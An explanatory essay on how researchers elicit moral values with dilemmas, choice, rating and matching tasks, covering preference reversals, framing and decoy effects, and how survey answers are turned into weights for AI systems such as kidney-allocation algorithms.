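# Eliciting human values with dilemmas and trade-off questions: when the answers are consistent and when they are not

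## What dilemmas and trade-off questions measure

Value elicitation means asking people structured questions to infer what they value and how strongly. Psychologists and economists have done it for decades, to explain behaviour or to put a price on goods that aren't sold in markets, and AI developers now do it too. In a typical question, from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants recruited online which of two patients should receive the one available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from a transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years and could work 30 hours a week. Only B is overweight.

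When investigators ask a respondent to choose between two fictional patients, they want to know how much weight the respondent gives to years of life, dependents and time spent in the queue. One answer reveals little, since a person who picks patient A may be counting years or dependents. Investigators therefore vary these features over many pairs and look for the weights that best reproduce the choices. They assume that the respondent would answer the same way tomorrow and that the answers came from the values they have in mind, but either assumption can be wrong.

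AI developers need such measurements because some of their systems make or guide choices with moral consequences. Boerstler and colleagues give the examples of autonomous vehicles in a collision and the allocation of scarce medical resources. Developers fit a model to people's answers and use it to constrain the system's choices, much as they train chatbots towards outputs people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). These surveys nearly always ask each person each question only once, so developers cannot tell a settled view from a passing one.

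### Values and the questions that probe them

Psychologists commonly define values as desirable goals that guide a person's attitudes and behaviour and that the person ranks by importance. *From Affect to Values* takes this definition from the Theory of Basic Human Values, which arranges ten types of value in a circle. Neighbouring types, such as stimulation and self-direction, have compatible goals, while types far apart, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. The ranking is the most informative part, because people who care about the same things can still disagree about which should take priority. But it doesn't show how much of one value a person would give up for another. For example, someone may generally put fairness above efficiency but have no idea how many years in a queue should offset five years of life.

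A dilemma is a described situation in which serving one value means giving up some or all of another, as in the kidney case. A trade-off question asks directly for the rate of exchange, such as how many extra years of life for A would make up for B's two extra years of waiting. People may find such questions distasteful, but governments answer them by default when they set budgets. As Baron and Leshner point out, spending more on one good means sacrificing others, including human life and health.

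Researchers can ask people about the same conflict in several formats. In a pairwise comparison, respondents see two options and say which should be chosen. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney decisions, describes this as a popular strategy for eliciting moral preferences for AI. In a rating task, respondents place one option on a scale, such as scoring a patient's claim to a kidney from 0 to 10. In a matching task, they fill in a missing quantity with the number that would make two options equally good.

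*The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic's review of experiments on choice, compares a pairwise comparison to a pan balance, which shows which of two objects is heavier. It compares ratings and matching tasks to a sliding scale, which gives each object its own reading. The two instruments put physical weights in the same order, but the two kinds of question often rank the same options differently.

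### Stability, agreement and validity

Researchers use "consistency" to mean several different things. One is response stability, which is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. On the measure that Boerstler and colleagues use, a participant who sees the same kidney comparison ten times and picks A eight times is 80% stable. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%.

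Agreement is how often different people give the same answer. A hundred doctors could split evenly over whether to spread resources equally across hospitals or to treat as many patients as possible, while each gave the same answer every time. Their answers would be completely stable, with no agreement beyond chance. High agreement with low stability is harder to get, because if nearly everyone picks the same patient on every occasion, hardly anyone can be changing their mind. When a population is divided, an investigator has to repeat the question to find out whether its members are wavering.

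People's stated preferences can also depend on the question format. Economists' theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same order of preference. Slovic describes an experiment with two highway-safety programmes, one of which, X, saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When respondents had to choose, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. For example, if the missing figure was the cost of X, which the first group had seen as $55 million, a respondent who filled in a lower figure implied that X was not worth $55 million, and so that they preferred the other programme. These groups' answers implied that only 4% favoured X. The 63-point gap is far too large to attribute to chance differences between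 the groups, though the experiment does not show that any individual was inconsistent, because different people answered the two versions.

A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if that answer reflects the value the investigator meant to measure. Schwarz (1994), in *Cognition, Communication, and Survey Measurement*, describes a survey that asked people to rate their success in life on an eleven-point scale. When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of respondents placed themselves below the midpoint, compared with only 13% when they ran from −5 to +5. The bottom of both scales was labeled "not at all successful", but respondents took this to mean a lack of outstanding achievements on the first scale and outright failure on the second. Each scale might well produce the same percentages if the survey were repeated, but the first would still give the wrong number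 to an investigator who wanted to count the people who feel they have failed.

### Retrieved or constructed

How to interpret an unstable answer depends on how people arrive at their answers. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff named two opposing views, which Schwarz compares. On the "articulated values" view, people have well-formed preferences about nearly any topic and retrieve them from memory when asked. On the "basic values" view, people have well-defined preferences only about a few familiar and important topics. For everything else, they work out an answer on the spot from whatever information is in front of them or comes to mind.

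Investigators who hold these two views would respond differently if answers about kidneys shifted with the order of the questions. Someone who holds the articulated-values view would conclude that the survey is faulty and revise it until the order stopped mattering. Someone who holds the basic-values view would expect the order to matter in any survey, and would try to help respondents reach a considered answer by pointing out the relevant facts and giving them a sensible frame of reference. Observers usually attribute the articulated-values view to economists, though some economists reject this as a caricature. Schwarz adds that many survey researchers share the view.

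Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, and the best evidence comes from gambles. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the second higher. Among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% still put a higher price on the second. This is a preference reversal, in which people prefer A to B under one question format and B to A under an equivalent one.

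There are two ways to explain a reversal. If a person's selling price really is what the bet is worth to them, then someone who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher has preferences that run in a circle:

price of safe bet ≈ safe bet ≻ long shot ≈ price of long shot > price of safe bet

Here ≻ means "preferred to" and ≈ means "exactly as good as". The alternative is that one of the ≈ signs is false, because pricing and choosing elicit different preferences. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a fixed sum of cash between a person's two prices and asking the person to choose between that sum and each bet. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, pricing and choosing gave different rankings, mostly because people had priced the long shot above the sum they would have taken for it. So most of these people had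 consistent preferences when choosing, and the inconsistency arose when they had to name a price.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, with a design that covered thirteen possible objections. One was that psychologists had run the earlier experiments, which might have made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have helped people discover preferences they already had, or they may have formed new ones in the market. The experiments fit both explanations. The difference may not matter much for moral questions, because a survey about kidneys, for example, includes no market that would correct inconsistent answers.

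Evidence from health care is more favourable to the retrieval view. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* found little sign that reflection changed people's preferences between states of health, and suggests that only a minority of people may form their preferences during elicitation. Variation in preferences had a limited effect on group averages, which is more reassuring for a planner who needs only the average than for anyone who wants to model individuals. *Preferences as fairness judgments* is more sceptical about health surveys, because it takes an enormous amount of mental work to produce a complete, consistent ranking of alternatives that does not depend on context.

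### People with no view at all

Both accounts assume that respondents have some basis for their answers. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many have none. He used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

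Converse used three interviews to test whether people who changed their answers had changed their minds. Answers in the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If opinions had been drifting, the second interview should have been the better predictor, because it was closer in time to the third. Converse concluded that the public divides into a group whose views never change and a group who answer at random, which he called the "black and white" model. Under this model, if 6 people in 20 have a fixed view and the other 14 guess between two answers, about 7 of the guessers will repeat their answer by chance, so about 13 of the 20 will give the same answer twice.

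The model fit the answers almost perfectly for one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electrical power. Converse had picked that question as the most likely to fit because it was abstract and recent events had given people little reason to change their minds. The other questions fit somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had actually changed their minds. The sharp division is therefore well supported for one topic, but extending it to the others is an extrapolation.

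A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. Unstable answers could come from bad wording instead, but Converse's reply to that objection has held up better than the model. He went back to the interviews, picked out people who had raised a topic unprompted, and looked at their answers to the standard question on it. Those answers were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty, even though the wording was the same for everybody. Reliability therefore depends on who is answering as well as on the question, and a single figure for a whole survey can hide one group that is nearly perfectly reliable and another that is guessing.

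### Settled values, unsettled applications

Most of this evidence fits a middle position between full retrieval and full construction better than it fits either extreme. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must build specific preferences from more basic values. As people do this, they look for cues, which may be helpful, irrelevant or manipulative.

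People's basic values do seem to be stable. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, a comparison of survey formats, uses life values to test them because these values typically change over years, while the experiments lasted minutes. A respondent can be sure that saving years of life matters and that people should not lose their place in a queue, but never have worked out how to weigh five years of life against two years of waiting. The survey may be the first time anyone has asked. Stable answers about general values therefore do not guarantee stable answers about who should get a kidney.

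If that is right, the designer of the survey influences the result. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accept this openly for surveys that put a money value on nature. They want designers to work as architects who help build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. But once the designer helps build the answer, "this is what people value" becomes a weaker claim, and the designer has to defend the process as well as report the number.

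### Stable answers that mislead

The best-known dilemmas in moral psychology show why even a stable answer cannot be taken at face value. In a sacrificial dilemma, the respondent says whether to kill one person to save several, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Researchers have usually classified a "yes" as a utilitarian judgment. Utilitarianism is the theory that one must always do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone's welfare equally. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2015) argues that the label is wrong.

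His main point is that ordinary morality already explains the "yes". Most people think that harming others is wrong, that saving lives is good, and that saving enough lives in an emergency can outweigh a rule against harm, though they disagree about how many are enough. Someone who thinks five is enough has not adopted a theory that also makes it right, even obligatory, to kill fifty people to save fifty-one. Many studies also ask only whether the act is acceptable, which doesn't distinguish people who think it is merely permitted from utilitarians, who think it is required.

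If people said "yes" out of concern for everyone's welfare, they should also show that concern elsewhere, for example by giving money to people in need in poor countries or by denying that compatriots come first. Kahane and his colleagues found either no relation or a negative one between saying "yes" and showing such concern. Psychopaths are also more willing than most people to endorse the sacrifice, probably not because they are unusually devoted to the common good. A few of those who say "yes" may still be real utilitarians, but these correlations show that the answer is a poor way to identify them.

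The level of agreement among respondents does not show what a dilemma measures either. Some researchers tried to improve the set of dilemmas by keeping only those that divide respondents. This removed some bad items, such as one about murdering an annoying architect, which no moral theory recommends. It also removed the case of a surgeon who could kill one person and use the organs to save five. Utilitarianism and its rivals disagree as sharply about this case as about any other, but almost everyone rejects the killing, so the case counted as "low conflict". Kahane objects that a dilemma's content, rather than the degree of consensus, determines which values it sets against each other.

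His criticism is aimed at the interpretation. An investigator who wants to know when people will accept harm in an emergency can still learn that from trolleys. It is the step from there to a general outlook that fails, and the same step is tempting with kidneys. A respondent who always passes over the obese patient may be guessing at how well the transplant will work, or may think that the patient is to blame. The choices are identical, and so is any weight that an investigator computes from them. But the first respondent would change their mind on learning that weight made no difference to the outcome, and the second might not. Choices alone will not separate the two, which is a good reason to ask people why they chose as they did, as the interviewers did in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*

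## Choosing the form of the question

A survey designer who wants people to compare two kidney patients must first decide how to ask the question. Respondents can choose between the patients, score each of them or fill in a missing number. They can see the patients together or one after the other, and read about lives saved or lives lost. These decisions don't change the patients or what a transplant would do for them, so under procedure invariance they shouldn't change the ranking. In experiments they often do, though some matter far more than others.

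### Choice, rating or matching

A pairwise choice is the easiest format to explain, and it resembles what a hospital does when it has one kidney to give. But each choice shows only which patient the respondent prefers, not by how much, and a respondent who thinks the two claims are equal cannot say so unless the designer adds an answer for that. Ratings allow ties, and respondents can rate one option without seeing any other. But respondents may read the rating scale in ways the designer did not expect, as in Schwarz's survey on success in life. Matching gives a rate of exchange directly, whereas a long series of choices would only narrow it down. It is also the hardest format, because respondents have to trade one attribute against the other explicitly.

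Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested whether all three formats produce the same ranking, which would let designers pick the most convenient one. In three studies (N = 500), participants judged how ethical it was to fund programmes for patients with a fictitious cancer. In each of nine pairs, one programme saved more patients, while the other saved fewer but spared them a symptom such as migraines, depression or painful mouth sores.

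Suppose, with made-up figures, that programme A saves 50% of patients but leaves them with mouth sores during treatment, while programme B saves 46% and prevents the sores. A respondent has to choose, and picks B. Two weeks later the same respondent sees the pair again with A's survival rate left blank, and has to say what rate would make A as ethical to fund as B. They write 48%. But A actually saves 50%, which is more than they asked for, so this answer implies that A is better. Let *s* be the number of percentage points of survival that the respondent would give up to spare patients the sores:

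choosing B over A implies *s* ≥ 50 − 46 = 4

matching A at 48% implies *s* = 48 − 46 = 2

No value of *s* satisfies both. An investigator who used only one format would have found a weight for suffering, with no sign that the other format would give a different one.

In Lemli and Landy's first study, each participant used a single format. Those who did the matching task favoured the more effective programme in 85% of pairs on average, compared with 60% for those who chose or rated. The two averages were three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.75; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Choice and rating did not differ reliably. In the second study, 138 students did the matching task and either the choice or the rating task, at least 13 days apart. The gap was smaller, at 59% for matching and 44% for choice or rating (d = 0.31).

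The second study also reports how individual students' preferences changed, which the averages don't show. On most pairs, 40% to 50% of the students who expressed a preference both times switched their preference from one programme to the other. Depending on the symptom, 24% to 33% reversed in the predicted direction, favouring survival only when matching, but 13% to 22% reversed in the opposite direction. The question format cannot easily explain the opposite reversals, so they roughly measure how often students waver anyway. Wavering probably accounts for about as many of the predicted reversals. Only the difference between the two rates, 4 to 19 percentage points, is evidence that the format shifted preferences in one direction.

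Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found the same pattern in sacrificial dilemmas, across six studies with 719 participants. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a conference poster by the same team, gives effect sizes for a version with 100 lives on one side and five on the other:

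| Comparison | Favoured direct killing to save 100, when matching | Favoured it in the other format | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching against choice, different people | 92% | 60% | 1.26 |
| Matching against rating, different people | 93% | 53% | 1.45 |
| Matching against choice or rating, same people two weeks apart | 86% | 53% | 0.81 |

These effects are very large, but the scoring probably inflates them. When the blank is the number saved by the direct killing, any answer below 100 counts as favouring it. Even someone who thinks the direct killing is so much worse that it would have to save 50 people, ten times as many as the indirect one, is counted as favouring it. So is a respondent who copies the visible number into the blank, whichever number is missing, because 5 is less than 100 and 100 is more than 5. The same is true of the survival rates in the cancer study. Some people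 who copy the number may sincerely believe that only the number of survivors matters, but others may not have understood the task. In the first cancer study, 102 of 251 participants failed an easy comprehension question. Lemli and Landy excluded them, but this probably did not catch every confused respondent.

### Why matching and choice disagree

The most popular explanation is the prominence hypothesis, which Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath proposed in 1988. It holds that people give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. When they choose, they can simply pick the option that is better on that attribute, whereas matching requires them to decide how much of one attribute they would trade for the other. Most people would say that lives are more important than money, so the hypothesis fits the highway-safety experiment, where respondents favoured the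 programme that saved more lives far more often in choice than in matching.

The cancer study is harder to explain this way, because lives counted for more there when people matched. The hypothesis can explain this only if mouth sores are more prominent than survival, and Lemli and Landy concede that this is far from clear. They suggest that an attribute may be prominent because it arouses feeling and requires no calculation, which would make the sores more prominent. That is plausible, but if researchers can tell which attribute is prominent only from which way the answers reversed, the hypothesis predicts nothing. Matching lowered the weight of lives against money and raised it against suffering, so a designer shouldn't assume that it always favours lives or always disfavours them.

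The result is also confounded, because each cancer programme gave survival as a number and described the symptom in words, and respondents always had to fill in the number. Matching may have drawn their attention to survival because survival matters, or merely because it was the figure they had to supply. Lemli and Landy suggest giving quality of life a number too, such as a patient's rating of discomfort out of ten. If matching still favoured survival, the reason could not be that only survival had a number.

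### One at a time or side by side

Researchers distinguish three ways of presenting options. In separate evaluation, each respondent sees only one option. In sequential evaluation, respondents see all the options, one at a time. In joint evaluation, they see the options side by side. Separate evaluation prevents one option from influencing how respondents judge another, but it leaves them without another option to compare it with.

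Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, put forward in 1996, holds that some quantities mean little without a comparison. For example, few people know whether a given success rate for a procedure is good or bad, but people can easily tell whether a clinic is far away. In an experiment that Lemli and Landy describe, people relied more on easily judged features such as travel distance when they judged health-care providers one at a time, and gave success rates more weight when the providers appeared together. The hypothesis explains why answers differ when options are shown one at a time or together, but not why choice and matching disagree, since respondents in both tasks have the two options in front of them.

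In their third study, Lemli and Landy kept the rating task the same and changed only how they presented the programmes. Participants who saw the programmes side by side rated the one with better survival as more ethical (d = 0.49), while those who saw one programme per page rated the two almost identically (d = 0.02). These results exclude the roughly half of participants who failed the comprehension check, but including them made little difference.

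In the poster's version with 305 participants, joint evaluation mostly removed a preference rather than reversing it. People who saw only one kind of killing gave an average rating of 1.32 to the indirect killing that saved five and 0.13 to the direct killing that saved 100. When the two were shown side by side, the ratings were 0.50 and 0.59. The order flipped, and the change between the two modes was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.09 is close to no preference when individual ratings have a standard deviation of nearly 3.

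Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found a clearer reversal with two versions of the trolley problem. In the "divert" version, flipping a switch sends a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the "drop" version, the switch opens a trapdoor that drops a large man in front of the boxcar, which kills him and saves five people. When participants saw only one version, 75.5% would divert the boxcar and 41% would drop the man. When another group saw both situations happening at once, with time to flip only one switch, 45% would drop the man, 18% would divert the boxcar and 37% would do nothing.

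Their explanation is that people who have to reconcile two cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" favours dropping, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Justifying diverting but not dropping takes a subtler principle, that one may cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. Earlier research had found that few people could state this principle even when their own judgments followed it.

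When people saw both versions together, the share who would drop the man barely changed, and more people did nothing than when the divert version appeared alone. Joint evaluation therefore did not simply make people utilitarian. The experimenters then asked those who had chosen to do nothing to choose again without that option. Of those asked what they "would" do, 19 of 30 chose to drop the man, as did 18 of the 32 asked what they "should" do. With these second choices included, about 65% favoured dropping and about a third diverting. In a further experiment that asked for moral ratings instead of actions, participants who saw only one version rated diverting as more moral than dropping (6.0 against 5.0 on a ten-point scale), while those who compared the two leaned slightly towards dropping (d = 0.21).

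### Adding a third option

Extra options in a survey question can affect the answers even if nobody wants them. Under standard theories of rational choice, a preference between A and B should not depend on what else is available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested this condition with rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33, so each would save about ten people on average. In one version, the third plan was a decoy with a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than A. In the other, the decoy had a 25% chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than B.

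The 51 students mostly stuck with the same plan, but in roughly 10% to 15% of cases they chose A when the decoy made A look good and B when it made B look good. Economists and psychologists call this the attraction effect. When the decoy was worse in only one respect, as here, 84% of the switches between A and B followed the attraction effect, compared with 33% when a control decoy was worse than both plans.

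The effect was less consistent in two larger experiments with more varied dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, or whether to pay more for a laptop from a company that treats its workers well. In the experiment with 475 participants, when the decoy was worse in one respect, 22% of answers switched to the option it was meant to favour and 15% switched away from it. When the decoy was worse in both respects, 23% switched each way, so there was no net effect. One reason may be that people disagreed about which option was worse. For example, the experimenters assumed that a robber who needed medicine for a sick child was more forgivable than one with a sick parent, but a respondent who thinks the opposite will see the decoy as the better option. In the experiment with 456 participants, who answered everything in one session, the two answers in a pair matched about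 80% of the time, and the decoy produced switches in only 9% to 10% of pairs.

Consumer research gives another reason to expect small effects outside surveys. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, report that the effect typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for its quality. Hao and Lewis did find the effect in some dilemmas with verbal attributes, such as how a company treats its workers, so it can occur without numbers. It is less clear whether more time would reduce the effect. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, found that it declines when people have time and incentive to reflect, but only in tasks with an objectively best answer. Hao and Lewis cite earlier evidence that it weakens under time pressure, and suggest that faster answers partly explain the lower rate of switching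 in their last experiment.

### Order and wording

When respondents answer several dilemmas, the earlier ones may affect their later answers. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal online review, gathered sixteen comparisons of different orderings and concluded that the effect is probably real, despite some sign that journals favoured positive results. The effect is concentrated in hard cases, which are often the ones investigators most want to ask about. People condemn murder for fun whatever they read beforehand, but they judge diverting a trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man in front of one. Earlier cases seem mostly to make later judgments stricter, not more lenient.

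Wording has attracted far more research, most of it based on a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. In the problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% of respondents preferred the certain programme. Only 22% preferred it when it was described as one under which "400 people will die".

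Few moral questions are this sensitive to wording. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description with an equivalent negative one. The average effect was d = 0.50, but it fell to 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect. That figure may not apply to every kind of wording. For example, *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, an experiment on how people judge those involved in the Tulsa Race Massacre, found no overall effect of blame framing, only an effect among participants who already knew about the event.

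Framing can affect many people even when the average effect is small. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis that treated a 20-point difference between two groups as a sign that 80% of people's judgments were unaffected by framing. Comparing groups shows only the net change, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. In the cancer study, the averages differed by 15 points, but almost half of the individual preferences changed.

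Disgust unrelated to the question seems to have little or no effect on moral judgment. Several early experiments suggested that people judge wrongdoing more severely after exposure to a bad smell or a disgusting film clip, but later teams failed to replicate some of these results. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an effect of d = 0.11, which vanished (d = −0.01) after correction for publication bias. Question designers therefore don't need to control for the smell of the room.

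This history is also a reason to be cautious about the large effects of matching, which come mainly from one research group, with samples of around a hundred people per comparison. The group registered most of its studies in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely, but independent replications could still find smaller effects.

### Whether a reversal is a mistake

Some scholars deny that people who reverse their preferences have made an error. On their view, a rating expresses a feeling, a choice expresses an ordering, and a matching answer expresses an estimate of worth. Someone can think that a painting is worth more than a bicycle and still prefer to have the bicycle without contradicting themselves.

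This defence is weak when the matching and choice questions are moral ones. Lemli and Landy point out that a respondent cannot consistently say that a programme saves enough people to justify its side effects, compared with the alternative, and also that the alternative is more ethical. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) tested the defence more directly by asking 115 participants, in every format, how strongly they believed that each killing was forbidden, permissible or required. Preferences still reversed between matching and the other two tasks. The study is small and shares the scoring problem described above, but its result makes it unlikely that differences in what was asked explain the whole effect.

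The defence works much better for joint and separate evaluation. Someone who sees a second programme learns what survival rate is achievable and can reasonably revise their rating. In the trolley experiment, the situation itself changed. A respondent who diverts the boxcar in the separate version abandons nobody they could otherwise have saved, but when both trains are coming and there is time for only one switch, diverting it means letting five people die to save three. A respondent could consistently divert the boxcar in the first situation and drop the man in the second. Critics of framing research similarly point out that the wording "200 people will be saved" does not specify what happens to the other 400. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* notes that in other domains some framing effects disappeared when researchers described the problem more fully.

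Hao and Lewis argue that even responding to decoys can be sensible. Someone unsure how much each option is worth gets a little extra evidence from easy comparisons with a third option, and a sensible strategy for using that evidence will produce preference reversals. In their replication with money gambles, students with more reversals chose bets with higher expected winnings. The rescue plans showed no such relationship, perhaps because nearly everyone was already choosing close to the best available.

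Careless thinking may also contribute. People who say they trust their intuitions reversed more often in both the cancer study (correlation 0.18) and the sacrificial dilemmas (correlation 0.24). People who did better on reasoning puzzles reversed less often in the cancer study, but not in the sacrificial dilemmas. These correlations are too weak for a designer to use in deciding which respondents to trust.

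### Fitting the format to the use

Even if a reversal is reasonable, an investigator who wanted one weight still has two. The best guide to the form of the question is the decision that the answers will inform. A system that allocates kidneys compares patients with one another, so its designers should ask respondents to choose between patients shown side by side. A regulator who has to decide how much extra survival would justify a painful treatment needs a threshold, which respondents can state directly in a matching task. If the system will choose from a list of several candidates, the survey should use realistic lists, because investigators can't learn from pairs whether a third candidate with no chance of being chosen changes the choice between the other two.

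When the intended use of the answers does not determine the format, it is worth giving some respondents a second format. If choices imply that sparing patients mouth sores is worth at least four points of survival and matching answers imply two, designers should report a range. Pooling the answers would produce a figure that depends on how many people got each format. In matching tasks, designers should also count how many respondents copied the visible number, and ask some of them why.

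Order and wording are easier to deal with. Designers can randomise the order and state both sides of each outcome, such as "200 people will live and 400 will die". Lemli and Landy observe that a clinician could emphasise survival by presenting treatments side by side, or quality of life by presenting them one at a time. Survey designers can shift the emphasis in the same way, so they should publish the exact question along with the weights to let readers see what respondents saw.

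## Turning answers into weights

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using survey answers to choose between sets that tie. They asked 100 people which attributes of a patient ought to count, and built profiles from the three most popular: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Two versions of each attribute (30 or 70 years old, for example) make eight patients, and another 289 people chose between them in all 28 pairs. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems in 94% of the pairs that included that patient, compared with 56% for the 70-year-old with the same habits and health.

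With only eight patients, investigators can give each one a separate score. But five features with five levels each make 3,125 possible patients and almost 4.9 million pairs, so investigators usually score the features and add up those scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that every option has a score, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

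ln [P(A) / P(B)] = score(A) − score(B)

P(A) is the probability that the respondent chooses A, and P(B) is 1 − P(A). Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when the two choices are equally likely. If *d* is the difference between the scores, rearranging gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

In the simplest version of the model, each score is a weighted sum of the patient's features. Suppose a respondent has invented weights of 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.50 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, so A scores 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents, so B also scores 2.0, and the model predicts that the respondent will pick each half the time. If B has only one dependent, B's score falls to 1.5, which is 0.5 below A's, and the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about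 62%.

Investigators have to work in the opposite direction, from choices to weights. If this respondent answered both questions many times, picking A 50% of the time in the first and 62% in the second, the log-odds would be 0 and about 0.5. Writing *y* for the weight of a year and *k* for the weight of a dependent:

10*y* − 2*k* = 0

10*y* − *k* = 0.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *k* = 0.50, and then *y* = 0.10. The second question alone would not have been enough to find both weights, because someone who gave dependents no weight and each year a weight of 0.05 would also choose A 62% of the time. Most surveys ask each question only once, so investigators can't solve equations like these directly. Instead, they use software to find the weights that make the whole list of answers most probable.

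The ratio of the weights, 0.50 / 0.10, is an exchange rate between the two values: one dependent makes up for five years of life. The individual weights are harder to interpret because each depends on its unit of measurement. If the survey had counted decades instead of years, the same respondent's weight for life gained would be 1.0, larger than the weight for a dependent. Doubling both weights keeps the exchange rate at five years but raises the chance of choosing A in the second question from 62% to 73%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how closely the answers follow the scores. When investigators pool many people's answers, small weights may mean that individuals answer inconsistently or that they disagree with one another.

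### What the exchange rate assumes

Saying that a dependent is worth five years assumes that every year counts equally, so that going from one year to two is worth as much as going from 20 to 21. It also assumes that a third dependent counts as much as the first, and that the value of a dependent does not depend on the patient's other features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) call this last assumption additive independence in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, and cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who attacked it in 1988 as "the additive fallacy". Kagan argued that the moral weight of one feature can depend on which others are present. For example, a respondent might think that having a young child matters a great deal if the transplant would let the patient live until the child grows up, but much less if it would add only a year.

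The survey must also include everything that respondents take into account. If it omits age and respondents guess that patients with dependents are younger, the weight for dependents will include some of the value they place on youth.

The model also reduces all the reasons on both sides to a single difference in score. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that the model therefore treats a respondent torn between two strong claims like one who is indifferent between them. It also treats each case separately, which leaves out priorities about the policy as a whole.

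### Choosing the next question

Some questions reveal almost nothing about a respondent's weights. Anyone who values years of life, for example, will prefer 20 years to 10 if the patients are otherwise identical. In active learning, software updates its estimate of the weights after each answer and then picks the question with the highest expected information. Suppose the answers so far fit any exchange rate from two to eight years per dependent. A good next question would offer a choice between a patient who gains 15 years and has no dependents and one who gains 10 years and has one dependent. A respondent with a rate below five years would choose the first patient, and one with a higher rate would choose the second, so a reliable answer would rule out half the range.

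Keswani and colleagues compared two kinds of active learning with asking random questions. In the first, they fitted a single set of weights and asked about the pair of options closest to a tie under those weights. In the second, Bayesian active learning, they tracked the many sets of weights that could explain the answers and asked about a pair for which those sets predicted different choices. The respondents were simulated, with 50 for each setting and between 3 and 15 features per option. After at most 50 questions, the researchers checked how often the fitted weights predicted a respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs. Both kinds of active learning beat random questions as long as the respondents had fixed weights and chose by adding up the weighted features.

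The researchers then had the respondents change their weights partway through. Some dropped every feature except the most important one, while others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When respondents simplified their preferences after ten questions, it overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions to refine weights the respondent no longer held.

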